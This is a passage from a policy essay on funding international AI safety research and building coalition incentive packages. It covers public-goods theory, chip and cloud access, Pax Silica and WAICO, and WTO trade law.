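Most safety research belongs in the open, so the coalition still needs a way to pay for it. How hard that is depends on how the members' contributions combine. In the earlier example of six states, the benefits of their testing programmes added up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that the total available to everyone can instead depend on the largest or smallest contribution. Barrett (2007), in *Why Cooperate?*, applies this idea to global problems. Every country's emission cuts help limit climate change, one country could deflect an asteroid for everyone, and polio survives if a single country fails to eradicate it.

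The table compares the three cases for six states. In every case, a programme costs the state that pays for it 10, and each state receives 24 if all six pay.

| | Total effort | Best single effort | Weakest participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Amount available to all** | Sum of the contributions | Largest contribution | Smallest contribution |
| **Benefit to each state** | 4 for every programme | 24 if anyone pays | 24 if everyone pays, otherwise 0 |
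| **One state's result if it alone pays** | −6 | 14 | −10 |
| **Its result if nobody pays** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Its result if all six pay** | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| **Its result if only the other five pay** | 20 | 24 | 0 |
| **AI safety task** | Searching many models for flaws | Inventing a way to detect deception by a model | Guarding copies of a dangerous model's weights |

When the benefit depends on the states' total effort, a state always does better by not paying. Searching for flaws works roughly this way, because one more team finds a few more problems and each state would rather another state paid for that team.

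When the result depends on the best single effort, any of the six states would pay if it were sure nobody else would, but each would rather another state paid. If they decide at the same time without consulting each other, paying and waiting are equally attractive when each state pays with a probability of about 16%. There is then a 35% chance that nobody pays, although any one of them would have gained 14 by paying. A coalition can solve this by agreeing whose turn it is to pay. It does not need a large penalty, because the chosen state gains by paying.

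If six states each hold a copy of the same dangerous model, a thief needs to steal only the worst-protected copy. No state gains by free-riding, since the benefit disappears if it stops paying for protection. But a state could pay 10 and get nothing because another state didn't pay. If the benefit to each state is 24, a state should pay only if it thinks the chance that all five others will pay is above 10 in 24, or about 42%. If it considers them equally reliable and their decisions independent, it has to be at least about 84% sure of each.

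One reluctant state can also make protection fail. If successful protection is worth only 8 to that state, it will not pay 10, even when the others do. The other five could give it 3 in total and each still come out 13.4 ahead. It might hold out for more because it knows they need it, but the other members have a strong reason to help a poorer state secure its copy.

Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, predicted that people would free-ride most when one contribution is enough and least when everyone's is needed, and their experiments strongly supported this. However, participants moved in sequence, which makes trust easier than it is between governments that act in secret. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, studied a weakest-participant good when each person knows only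 their own costs. They found that several stable outcomes were possible even among otherwise identical people, and that the best of these was still inefficient.

Real tasks rarely fit one column. The economist Todd Sandler, among others, has studied milder cases in which the second-best effort still adds something, or a strong contribution partly makes up for a weak one. For example, a second laboratory that repeats a safety experiment adds less than the first but may find a mistake.

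### Why states pay for research they could get free

Sometimes one state gains enough from sharing safety knowledge to provide it alone. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war, so Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had these devices too. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

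Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might provide AI safety in the same way, because it serves their interests. They also warn that powers acting alone could worsen a race between them. Providing safety this way does not create a coalition, because the recipient benefits without promising anything.

CGIAR, a network of crop-research centres founded in 1971, develops wheat, rice and other crops that breeders around the world can use. Voluntary contributions from governments, foundations and development banks have sustained it for more than fifty years. But it relies heavily on a few large donors, and it lost a major one when the United States dismantled its foreign aid agency in 2025. American farmers could still grow crops descended from the centres' varieties, so the withdrawal did them little harm at first.

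Contributors may also get benefits that readers of the published results do not. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has to make its results public, and its members pay roughly in proportion to national income. In return they vote on what CERN builds, and their companies and citizens receive most of its contracts and staff jobs. In 2009 Austria's science minister announced that the country would leave to save money. Austrian physicists protested, and the chancellor overruled the minister within two weeks. Austria could still have read CERN's papers after leaving, but its physicists stood to lose their role in the research.

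Some of these benefits do not require full membership. The United States has never been a member of CERN, but it helped pay for the Large Hadron Collider, and many American physicists work there. A laboratory that needs outsiders' money and equipment cannot easily refuse them a role.

Suppose a government pays $50 million a year towards a shared AI safety laboratory. The table lists what the government gets back each year.

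| Benefit | Value |
|---|---|
| **Its own gain from the extra research it pays for** | $15 million |
| **Skills that its staff bring home** | $20 million |
| **Seeing results before others** | $10 million |
| **Profit on contracts for its companies** | $8 million |
| **Total** | $53 million |

The government comes out $3 million ahead, so it pays. If the laboratory published everything at once, the government would lose the benefit of seeing results early, the total would fall to $43 million, and the government would do better to leave. A short delay can therefore help fund open research, though delaying an urgent safety finding would endanger everyone.

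A government can also gain influence by giving its work away. Britain's AI Security Institute wrote a testing platform called Inspect, and a Singaporean foundation wrote another called Moonshot. Bucknall and colleagues report that the international network of institutes used both in a joint test. Because Britain released Inspect publicly, other institutes can adopt it, and those that do also adopt some of its British designers' ideas about how to run a test.

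Pooling money has drawbacks. Bucknall and colleagues cite ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, as a case where rivals share costs too large for one country, but they note that it is nine years behind schedule and that private companies may overtake it. AI changes much faster than fusion, so a laboratory that needed every member's approval for each decision could spend years on models that nobody uses any more.

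The coalition could also pair open research with a scarce benefit reserved for contributors, what Olson called a selective incentive. The global system for sharing flu viruses moved in this direction after a dispute. In 2007 Indonesia stopped routinely sending bird flu samples to the World Health Organization's laboratories, complaining that foreign companies used such samples to make vaccines Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 the organization's member states agreed that companies using the system would help pay for it and set aside vaccines or other help for countries in need. An AI coalition could similarly publish its research but reserve computing time for states that contributed to it.

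### Making each contribution depend on the others

If the six states decide only once, nothing protects the states that pay from those that don't. Barrett (1999) calls this one-round game "fatal to the collective good". States that deal with each other every year can instead agree to keep paying only while everyone else does.

In the total-effort case, a state that keeps its promise receives 14 a year. If it stops paying, it receives 20 until the others notice and stop too, and nothing after that. Let *β* be how much the government values a benefit next year compared with the same benefit now. If the others notice after one year, it keeps paying when

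$$\frac{14}{1-\beta}\ge 20$$

which means that *β* must be at least 0.3. Most governments are patient enough for that. If the others need *n* years to notice, the condition becomes *β*<sup>*n*</sup> ≥ 0.3, so *β* has to be at least 0.55 for two years and 0.67 for three. Fast detection therefore helps to keep impatient governments in the agreement.

But the states that carry out the threat would also hurt themselves. If one of the six stops paying, the other five would each give up a gain of 10 a year by stopping too, so the cheat may expect them to forgive it. They could punish it with less loss to themselves by withholding something from it alone, but they cannot do that with published research.

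Two partners can respond to each other more directly. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025 the two companies tested each other's publicly available models for safety problems and published the results. Either could have refused if the other had backed out. The public got the findings free, but only the two companies got a competitor's help in checking their models.

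The Open Skies Treaty extended this kind of exchange to more than thirty countries. Members could fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to observe military activity, using sensors of an agreed resolution. The United States accused Russia of restricting some flights and responded by limiting Russian flights over parts of US territory. The United States left the treaty in 2020, and Russia left the next year. Being able to restrict each other's flights in return did not keep either country in the treaty once both governments valued it less.

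### Where rivals could work together

A coalition that includes rivals must also decide which research is safe to share with them. American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, Chinese researchers overtook British ones in 2017 as Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors. The American and Chinese governments have worked together much less, though in November 2024 they agreed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

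Bucknall and colleagues assessed four kinds of work for four risks of working with a rival: the research could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Work | Main reason for or against sharing it with a rival |
|---|---|
| **Ways to verify claims about AI, such as how much computing a developer used** | They mostly confirm a claim without making models more capable, although inspectors might see secrets |
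| **Common protocols, such as how to report an incident** | They can be based on what both sides already know, although states may push rules that favour their own companies |
| **Shared infrastructure, such as computers and software** | A rival could use it to build dangerous systems or tamper with it |
| **Evaluations of dangerous abilities** | Tests involving biological or nuclear weapons could reveal national secrets |

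They conclude that verification and protocols are the easier places to start, without ruling out the other two. They do not compare how much each of the four would benefit the participants, so their results help a coalition decide what it can safely share but do not show whether sharing it would persuade a state to join.

Verification deserves the most attention because agreements that depend on trust need it. A state guarding a dangerous model wants to know that the other copies are secure, and a state that pays for testing wants to know quickly if another state has stopped paying. Openness makes verification tools more useful, since a government will not trust a tool that only its rival can examine. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools publicly and paying people who find flaws in them, which would make it harder to hide a backdoor.

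These tools are still immature, especially for tracking computing power. Governments may have to rely at first on visits by inspectors and spot checks of chip shipments.

### When open research is enough

Open research could hold together a coalition that asks its members only to fund and carry out research. The costs of membership are modest, and the skills, jobs and influence that members gain could offset much of them. The coalition would be most stable if it had a few large contributors that would keep paying even if others left, and if it regularly published what each member had done.

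A coalition that also asks members to restrain their AI companies needs to offer much larger benefits. In the example of the shared laboratory, skills, early results and contracts were worth $38 million a year, less than 1% of the $4 billion net cost of accepting the rules. Even a laboratory ten times as large would cover less than a tenth of that cost.

Research can still persuade an outsider to join by making the rules cheaper to follow. In the earlier example of the outsider and the members' chips, cutting the cost of the rules by $1 billion a year was enough to make joining worthwhile again. Better testing methods could produce that saving without weakening the rules. The members would want to publish these methods so that an outside government could test them and confirm that the rules have become cheaper.

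Research could also convince a government that its own AI projects are dangerous enough to restrain without any reward, as MIRI expects. That conviction would be enough if each state's restraint protected its own citizens whatever the others did. If one careless state could still cause the disaster, each government would also need proof that the rest were complying. With thirty members and the same costs and benefits as in the weakest-participant example, each government would have to be 97% sure that each of the others was complying.

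## Putting a package together and checking that it holds

Most of the benefits examined so far are too small on their own to persuade a government to join. In the earlier examples, better models were worth $1.1 billion a year to an outsider, early test results $240 million, recognition of certificates $120 million and research visits $100 million. Together they come to about $1.6 billion, or two fifths of the $4 billion net cost of joining. Chips and cloud computing would have to supply the rest.

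### The seven benefits compared

The table rates each benefit on the five questions about withholding. "Good" means the answer helps a coalition withhold the benefit, and "poor" means it makes withholding harder.

| | Who can refuse? | Can they recognise outsiders? | What does refusal cost? | Can they take it back? | How weak is the substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advanced chips** | Good: few makers, one export law | Fair: shell companies | Fair: cheap only in a shortage | Poor: only later orders | Good: Huawei has none to spare yet |
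| **Cloud computing** | Good: the chips' owner | Fair: hidden parent companies | Fair: cheap while demand is high | Good: refuse the next hour | Fair: smuggled chips |
| **Frontier models** | Fair: the developer or Washington | Fair: only named customers | Poor: nearly the whole fee | Good: close the account | Poor: open models months behind |
| **Test results and early testing** | Fair: developers choose testers | Good: a few known institutes | Fair: outsiders stay exposed | Fair: future tests only | Poor: published findings |
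| **Recognition of certificates** | Good: a government decision | Good: certificates name the tester | Good: little, for a large market | Good: overnight | Poor: a second test |
| **Researcher mobility** | Good: border officials | Good: passports | Poor: the host loses talent | Fair: the next visa, not the knowledge | Poor: other countries' visas |
| **Safety knowledge** | Poor: nobody, once published | Poor: readers are anonymous | Poor: members are less safe | Poor: copies remain | Poor: an identical copy |

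The number of good ratings is a misleading measure of how much a benefit matters. Recognition has four, more than any other benefit, but it matters little because a company can pay for a second test. Chips have a poor rating for recovery but matter more, because an outsider without them has few alternatives.

Withholding one benefit can hurt an outsider more when the members also withhold another. Suppose an outsider gains $10 billion a year, after what it pays, from using the members' chips, which it can either buy or rent. If the members refuse only to sell or only to rent, the outsider uses the other option and still gains $9 billion. If they refuse both, it has to use other hardware and gains $4 billion. Each refusal alone costs the outsider $1 billion, but the two together cost it $6 billion. This is why renting chips abroad did so much to undo the American controls on chip sales.

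A sensible package would therefore combine chips and rented computing, with as much as possible rented so that members can cut off a state that breaks the rules. Early access to defensive models and places on testing teams would come next. Recognition and research visits would take little effort to add. Safety knowledge should stay outside the package, since withholding it makes members less safe.

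Training may deserve more weight than a coalition's founders would give it. The United Nations collected more than 1,500 written submissions before holding its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that governments were the only group to rank help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first.

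### The same offer to three states

In the following invented example, three states receive the same offer, and each joins if its expected loss from staying out exceeds its net cost of complying. The amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

| | Chip-making ally | Large buyer with alternatives | Small state with little AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value of the package, *V*** | 9 | 20 | 0.30 |
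| **Value of the best substitute, *S*** | 3 | 15 | 0.10 |
| **Chance that exclusion works, *p*** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| **Expected loss from staying out, *p*(*V* − *S*)** | 5.4 | 4.0 | 0.18 |
| **Cost of the rules, *c*** | 6 | 9 | 0.05 |
| **Safety it gains from its own compliance, *g*** | 2 | 2 | 0.08 |
| **Net cost of complying, *c* − *g*** | 4 | 7 | −0.03 |
| **Result** | Joins because of the package | Stays out | Would join anyway |

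The ally manufactures chips but depends on the members for chip designs and frontier models. Its $6 billion cost includes $2 billion in sales that it has to refuse to the large buyer while that buyer stays out. The small state has no frontier developers to regulate, so it pays for little more than an inspection office.

The members should recruit the ally first. If the ally stayed out and kept selling to the buyer, the buyer's substitute might be worth $19 billion instead of $15 billion, and the buyer's expected loss would fall from $4 billion to $0.8 billion. If the buyer joined after the ally, the ally would get its $2 billion in sales back and have even less reason to leave.

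Better enforcement would not persuade the buyer to join, because even perfect exclusion would cost it only $5 billion. The members could add a tariff that costs the buyer more than $3 billion, or loosen the rules so that complying costs it less than $6 billion. Looser rules are risky because a large buyer with its own AI developers is probably the state whose compliance matters most.

The small state does not need the package until someone offers it money to become a compute haven. If a developer offered it $100 million a year to host a data centre without safety rules, joining the coalition would mean giving up that income, and its net cost of complying would rise to $70 million. The package, worth $180 million, would then keep it in the coalition, but would not match an offer of $300 million.

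If the members gave the small state nothing because it would join anyway, other governments would have a reason to pretend to be reluctant, which is Samuelson's problem of false signals. The members can avoid this by publishing a single offer, and they give up little by including small states in it.

### Rewards, penalties and shared power

Members bear the cost of a reward when a state joins and the cost of a penalty when it stays out. Suppose ten states are deciding whether to join. The reward would cost the members $1 billion for each state that joins, and the penalty, a refusal to sell, would cost them $3 billion for each state that stays out. If eight join, the rewards cost $8 billion and the penalties $6 billion. If seven join, the rewards cost $7 billion and the penalties $9 billion. Penalties are therefore cheaper for a coalition that expects nearly everyone to join, provided that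 outsiders do not retaliate.

Penalties also cause more resentment. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examine how states that lead in AI could share resources, access to models or money with others. Tying this access to safety rules could encourage governments to cooperate. They also identify five possible problems:

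- Markets may spread the benefits anyway.
- The parties' interests may conflict too much for a deal.
- Sharing may put dangerous capabilities in more hands.
- Leading states may hold back what is most valuable for strategic reasons.
- Powerful states may use the benefits to coerce weaker ones.

Coercion is the hardest of these for a coalition to avoid, because its plan depends on attaching conditions. Dennis and colleagues point out that this pressure may look like an advantage to a leading state and a threat to a state that wants control over its own technology. A coalition can at least limit its conditions to AI safety and publish them in advance. A government will more readily accept inspections of large data centres than demands that expand to include its votes at the United Nations.

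Some states may want influence more than goods. The essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power much as it was, from power-sharing, which significantly strengthens the recipient relative to the provider. Monitored access to a model is benefit-sharing, while unmonitored access to the best models, or a real say in whether to develop the next one, is power-sharing. The line is blurry because a large enough irrevocable payment also changes the balance of power.

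The essay suggests that a provider could keep a shared model from shifting power by offering a version one to three generations old, restricting it to a narrow task or slowing it down. These precautions make the offer worth little to an outsider that can download an equally good open-weight model.

A vote on the coalition's rules has no such substitute and can't be smuggled. If a vote were worth $4 billion a year to the large buyer, the buyer's loss from staying out would rise from $4 billion to $8 billion, more than its $7 billion net cost of complying. The founders would give up some control, and the buyer might use its vote to weaken the rules. The founders could reduce that risk by requiring a large majority to loosen a safety rule and a smaller one to tighten it.

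### Making the promise believable

Benefits that a coalition can withdraw help to keep a state compliant, but the state may fear losing them without good reason. Suppose closing a dangerous AI programme would cost the state $4 billion now, and the coalition promises it computing time worth $1.5 billion a year for five years. If the state thinks the promise has a 90% chance of surviving each year, the offer is worth about $5.5 billion and the state accepts. If it thinks the chance is 70%, the offer is worth only about $2.9 billion and it refuses.

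Many governments would choose the lower figure because of Washington's reversals over the H20 chip, the AI Diffusion Rule and Anthropic's models. A government that gave up its own AI programme in return for American supplies would be betting that Washington would not reverse itself again.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests several ways to make a promise more credible. The provider can build a record by keeping smaller promises first, let an international body check its compliance, or put the agreement in a treaty that Congress ratifies. It can also deposit something valuable that it loses if it breaks the deal. In the example, suppose the members place $2 billion with a third party, which pays the money to the state if they stop supplying it. If the deal has a 70% chance of surviving each year, the deposit raises its expected value by about $1.7 billion, to $4.6 billion, and the state accepts.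 The deposit would also give the members another reason to keep supplying the state.

Both sides could instead proceed in small steps. If the state closed a quarter of its programme at a time and received a quarter of the benefits after each step, a broken promise would cost it about $1 billion instead of $4 billion. The essay recommends steps that either side can reverse, such as halting a programme before dismantling it.

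These methods may all fail if one country gets far enough ahead. According to the essay, very advanced AI could make the leader so rich and secure that it could break almost any agreement without suffering much for it. Other governments might refuse a deal as soon as they believed this was coming, even if they were wrong. A coalition that wants to trade benefits for restraint should therefore make its agreements while its members still need one another.

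Benefits that are hard to reverse also bind a member to the coalition, because switching to another supplier becomes expensive. *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), by the technology analyst Ryan Fedasiuk in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, argues that a country that builds on American chips, cloud services and models will face switching costs for decades. This would keep *S* low after a state joined. But a government that foresees being locked in will ask for stronger guarantees before joining, and Fedasiuk warns of a backlash if Washington treats its partners as vassals.

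### Pax Silica

The United States has been assembling a real package since December 2025, when it launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the minerals, energy, chips and data centres that AI needs. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven original signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 the group had 25 signatories, including the European Union.

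The non-binding *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its members to very little. They support trusted supply chains, closer screening of investments and cooperation to protect sensitive technology. They also say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the full range of AI technology. The declaration imposes no duty to test models, license developers or report accidents.

At a summit in June 2026, 35 countries signed a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which supports "pro-innovation regulation" and wider access to computing. *Pax Silica's Cookie-Crumb Investments Will Not Feed the Philippines* (Gabriela, 2026) reports that 23 of them were Pax Silica members and 12 were not. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (The National, *US expands Pax Silica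 consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). Pax Silica therefore doesn't show whether a coalition can use benefits to get states to accept safety rules, but it does provide evidence on whether a large group can keep its benefits for members.

So far Pax Silica has had few benefits to withhold from outsiders. Members can take part in shared investment projects, and Washington plans a scheme called Pax Pass to speed up trusted shipments of chips and minerals. Tanner and colleagues report that the State Department expected to fund three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million, beginning with a pilot in Panama. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean supports the initiative but finds few tangible results. He notes that the second phase of Pax Pass would include Indonesia, which has not joined Pax Silica and is a founding member of China's rival organisation.

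Membership has not brought reliable access to American chips or models either. The June order against Anthropic cut off foreigners from member states along with everyone else, less than two weeks before the summit. In November, Washington imposed new chip licence requirements on Singapore, one of the original signatories. G7 leaders discussed a separate "trusted partners" scheme for access to American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Three G7 members, France, Italy and Canada, had not signed the Pax Silica declaration in their own names.

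Some members are also working on their own substitutes. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents signing as contributing to the EU's technological sovereignty. Shortly before signing, the Commission had proposed measures to strengthen Europe's chip supply.

### The letter telling countries to choose

China's rival group is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Kazakhstan joined WAICO three weeks after joining Pax Silica and is the only country known to belong to both.

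On 14 August, Reuters reported in *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 signatories of the June statement, warning that countries would be excluded from the American coalition if they also joined China's. According to *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft read, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when Washington would send it.

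The letter seems to have remained a draft. On 7 September Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026) still described it as unsent, and no later report of its delivery has emerged. But a senior American diplomat, Paul Kapur, reportedly told officials in Kazakhstan in person in late August that he was concerned about the country's membership of two incompatible groups. Around the same time, Kazakhstan's president told China's state news agency that his country's approach to fair access to AI was in line with China's. There was no sign that Kazakhstan had left either group.

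WAICO had grown to 38 members by 19 August, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). The growth shows that many governments saw enough value, or few enough drawbacks, in joining China's group. It does not show that the letter backfired, because most of that month had passed before the draft leaked.

The threat had several weaknesses. The draft did not name China, set a deadline, define a conflicting commitment or specify how Washington would enforce its demand, according to an analysis cited in bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* (2026). Twelve of the recipients did not belong to Pax Silica, so they had no membership to lose.

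Carrying out the threat to expel Kazakhstan would also hurt the United States. Kazakhstan mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Washington wanted Kazakhstan in the group for its minerals, so expelling it would defeat that purpose.

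A ban on joining another organisation is also a poor safety rule. Kazakhstan's published summary of the WAICO agreement mentions no duty to share data, computing or controlled technology. The United States could instead give Kazakhstan access to advanced chips on condition that it keeps them secure, and continue to work with it on uranium. Helberg suggested something similar in January, when he said that minerals and chipmaking differ in sensitivity. A state could then belong to both groups as long as it met the security conditions.

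### Signs that a package is failing

A package can fail in four main ways, and each leaves evidence before members start to leave.

| What goes wrong | Sign to look for | Where it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders buy the good anyway** | Their price falls towards the members' price | Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad |
| **Members resell it** | A country imports more chips than it can power | Servers sent to Thailand |
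| **The holder sells for profit** | Licences depend on fees or sales | H200 chips for China |
| **The benefit does not depend on keeping the rules** | A state breaks a rule and keeps its supply | Chip deals that require no AI safety rules |

Smuggled chip sales go unreported, so the coalition can use black-market prices to check whether its refusal to sell still hurts outsiders. If smuggled chips cost twice the normal price, it does. If that premium falls, either smuggling has become easier or substitutes have improved, and the coalition has lost leverage in both cases.

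Electricity records can reveal resale. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 100,000 H100s need 150 megawatts. If a member has imported that many but its AI data centres draw only 60 megawatts at full load, that is enough power for only about 40,000 chips. Inspectors should ask where the other 60,000 are. Some may be in storage or waiting for a building, so the gap justifies an inspection but doesn't prove smuggling.

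Selling for profit is harder to stop when the seller is the coalition's leader. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the US government charges a 25% fee on advanced chips bound for China, collecting it as an import tariff when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan for a security review. At an assumed $30,000 each, the 450,000 H200s in the earlier example would bring in about $3.4 billion. A government that relies on this income has a reason to approve sales whatever the buyer's government does about safety. The technology policy analyst Pablo Chavez, quoted in an article for the Washington think tank CEPA, says the arrangement holds the coalition to rules but exempts the US government.

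Members can test whether a benefit depends on the rules by asking what a state would lose if it repealed its AI safety law. Under the AI Diffusion Rule and Project Glasswing, it would have lost nothing, because their conditions mostly concerned the security of companies. A coalition could also publish each member's violations every year beside the benefits it received, so that other members would soon notice if the worst offenders got as much as everyone else.

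Members can also use the joining condition to estimate how close they are to losing a state. In the three-state example, the ally stays only while its substitute is worth less than about $4.6 billion a year. The substitute is worth $3 billion a year today, so if that value rises by $0.5 billion each year, the coalition has about three years to improve the package or make the rules cheaper to follow.

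### Does exclusion sacrifice visibility and legitimacy?

*The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), a response to Amodei's proposal, argues that a closed group cannot manage a global danger. A biological weapon made with the help of AI could kill people in any country, so the group needs to see the risks wherever they are, including in states it distrusts. Governments are also more likely to follow rules they helped write. Ryan prefers a model like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which include rivals. He wants the United Nations to begin work on verifying frontier AI and to give the most exposed countries a central role in setting standards.

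Refusing to sell chips can make their use harder to monitor. A data centre that buys chips legally can agree to inspections, while smuggled chips may end up where inspectors can't find them. Another advantage of rented computing is that the provider knows how much each customer uses. A coalition could also offer every state inspections, incident alerts and a role in drafting standards, and reserve only chips and computing for states that follow the rules.

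Almost any state could join the nuclear treaty, and most did. It allows members to send nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under international safeguards. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, so broad participation did not guarantee that every state's nuclear activities would be visible. Ryan also acknowledges that states can find it hard to agree on verification, as when talks on inspections for biological weapons collapsed in 2001.

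His objection is therefore much stronger against a fixed list of democracies than against a coalition that any complying state can join. Open entry does not fully answer the point about legitimacy, because the founders will have written the first rules. They could schedule an early review with an equal vote for later members, though they would then have to share power.

### Does discrimination breach trade law?

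Aaronson (2025) warns in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that chip export controls and computing subsidies closed to foreign firms could violate the trade norm of non-discrimination. She argues that such policies mostly help countries that already have large technology companies, and could reduce trust between governments. A coalition that sells only to its members would be openly discriminating against outsiders.

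Of the exceptions in trade agreements, the one for national security fits chip controls best. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, a government may take measures it considers necessary for its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including an emergency in international relations. In 2019, a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review whether those circumstances existed. The United States maintains that each government decides this for itself.

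A government could more easily use this exception to justify refusing to sell advanced chips to a military rival than to justify a tariff on shoes from a neutral country. The 25% fee weakens the security argument, because a government that sells a chip to its main rival can hardly claim that selling the same chip to Brazil would endanger its security.

A coalition could also rely on the exceptions for public-interest measures. Mavroidis and Tarr use these exceptions in *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* to defend a climate club that penalizes outsiders. They rely mainly on the exception for conserving natural resources, which would not cover AI, but they also cite the exception for protecting life and health, which might. They draw on earlier rulings that discrimination must be reasonably connected to its purpose, and that a country must be able to qualify through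 different rules that achieve the same result. They admit that their proposal raises unsettled legal questions.

Following those rulings would improve an AI coalition even if no one sued. Members would apply the safety rules to their own companies, admit any state that achieved the same level of safety by its own methods, and withhold only things connected to the danger. A demand that countries stay out of WAICO would probably not meet the standard in those rulings, because staying out of an organisation does not make a country's AI safer.
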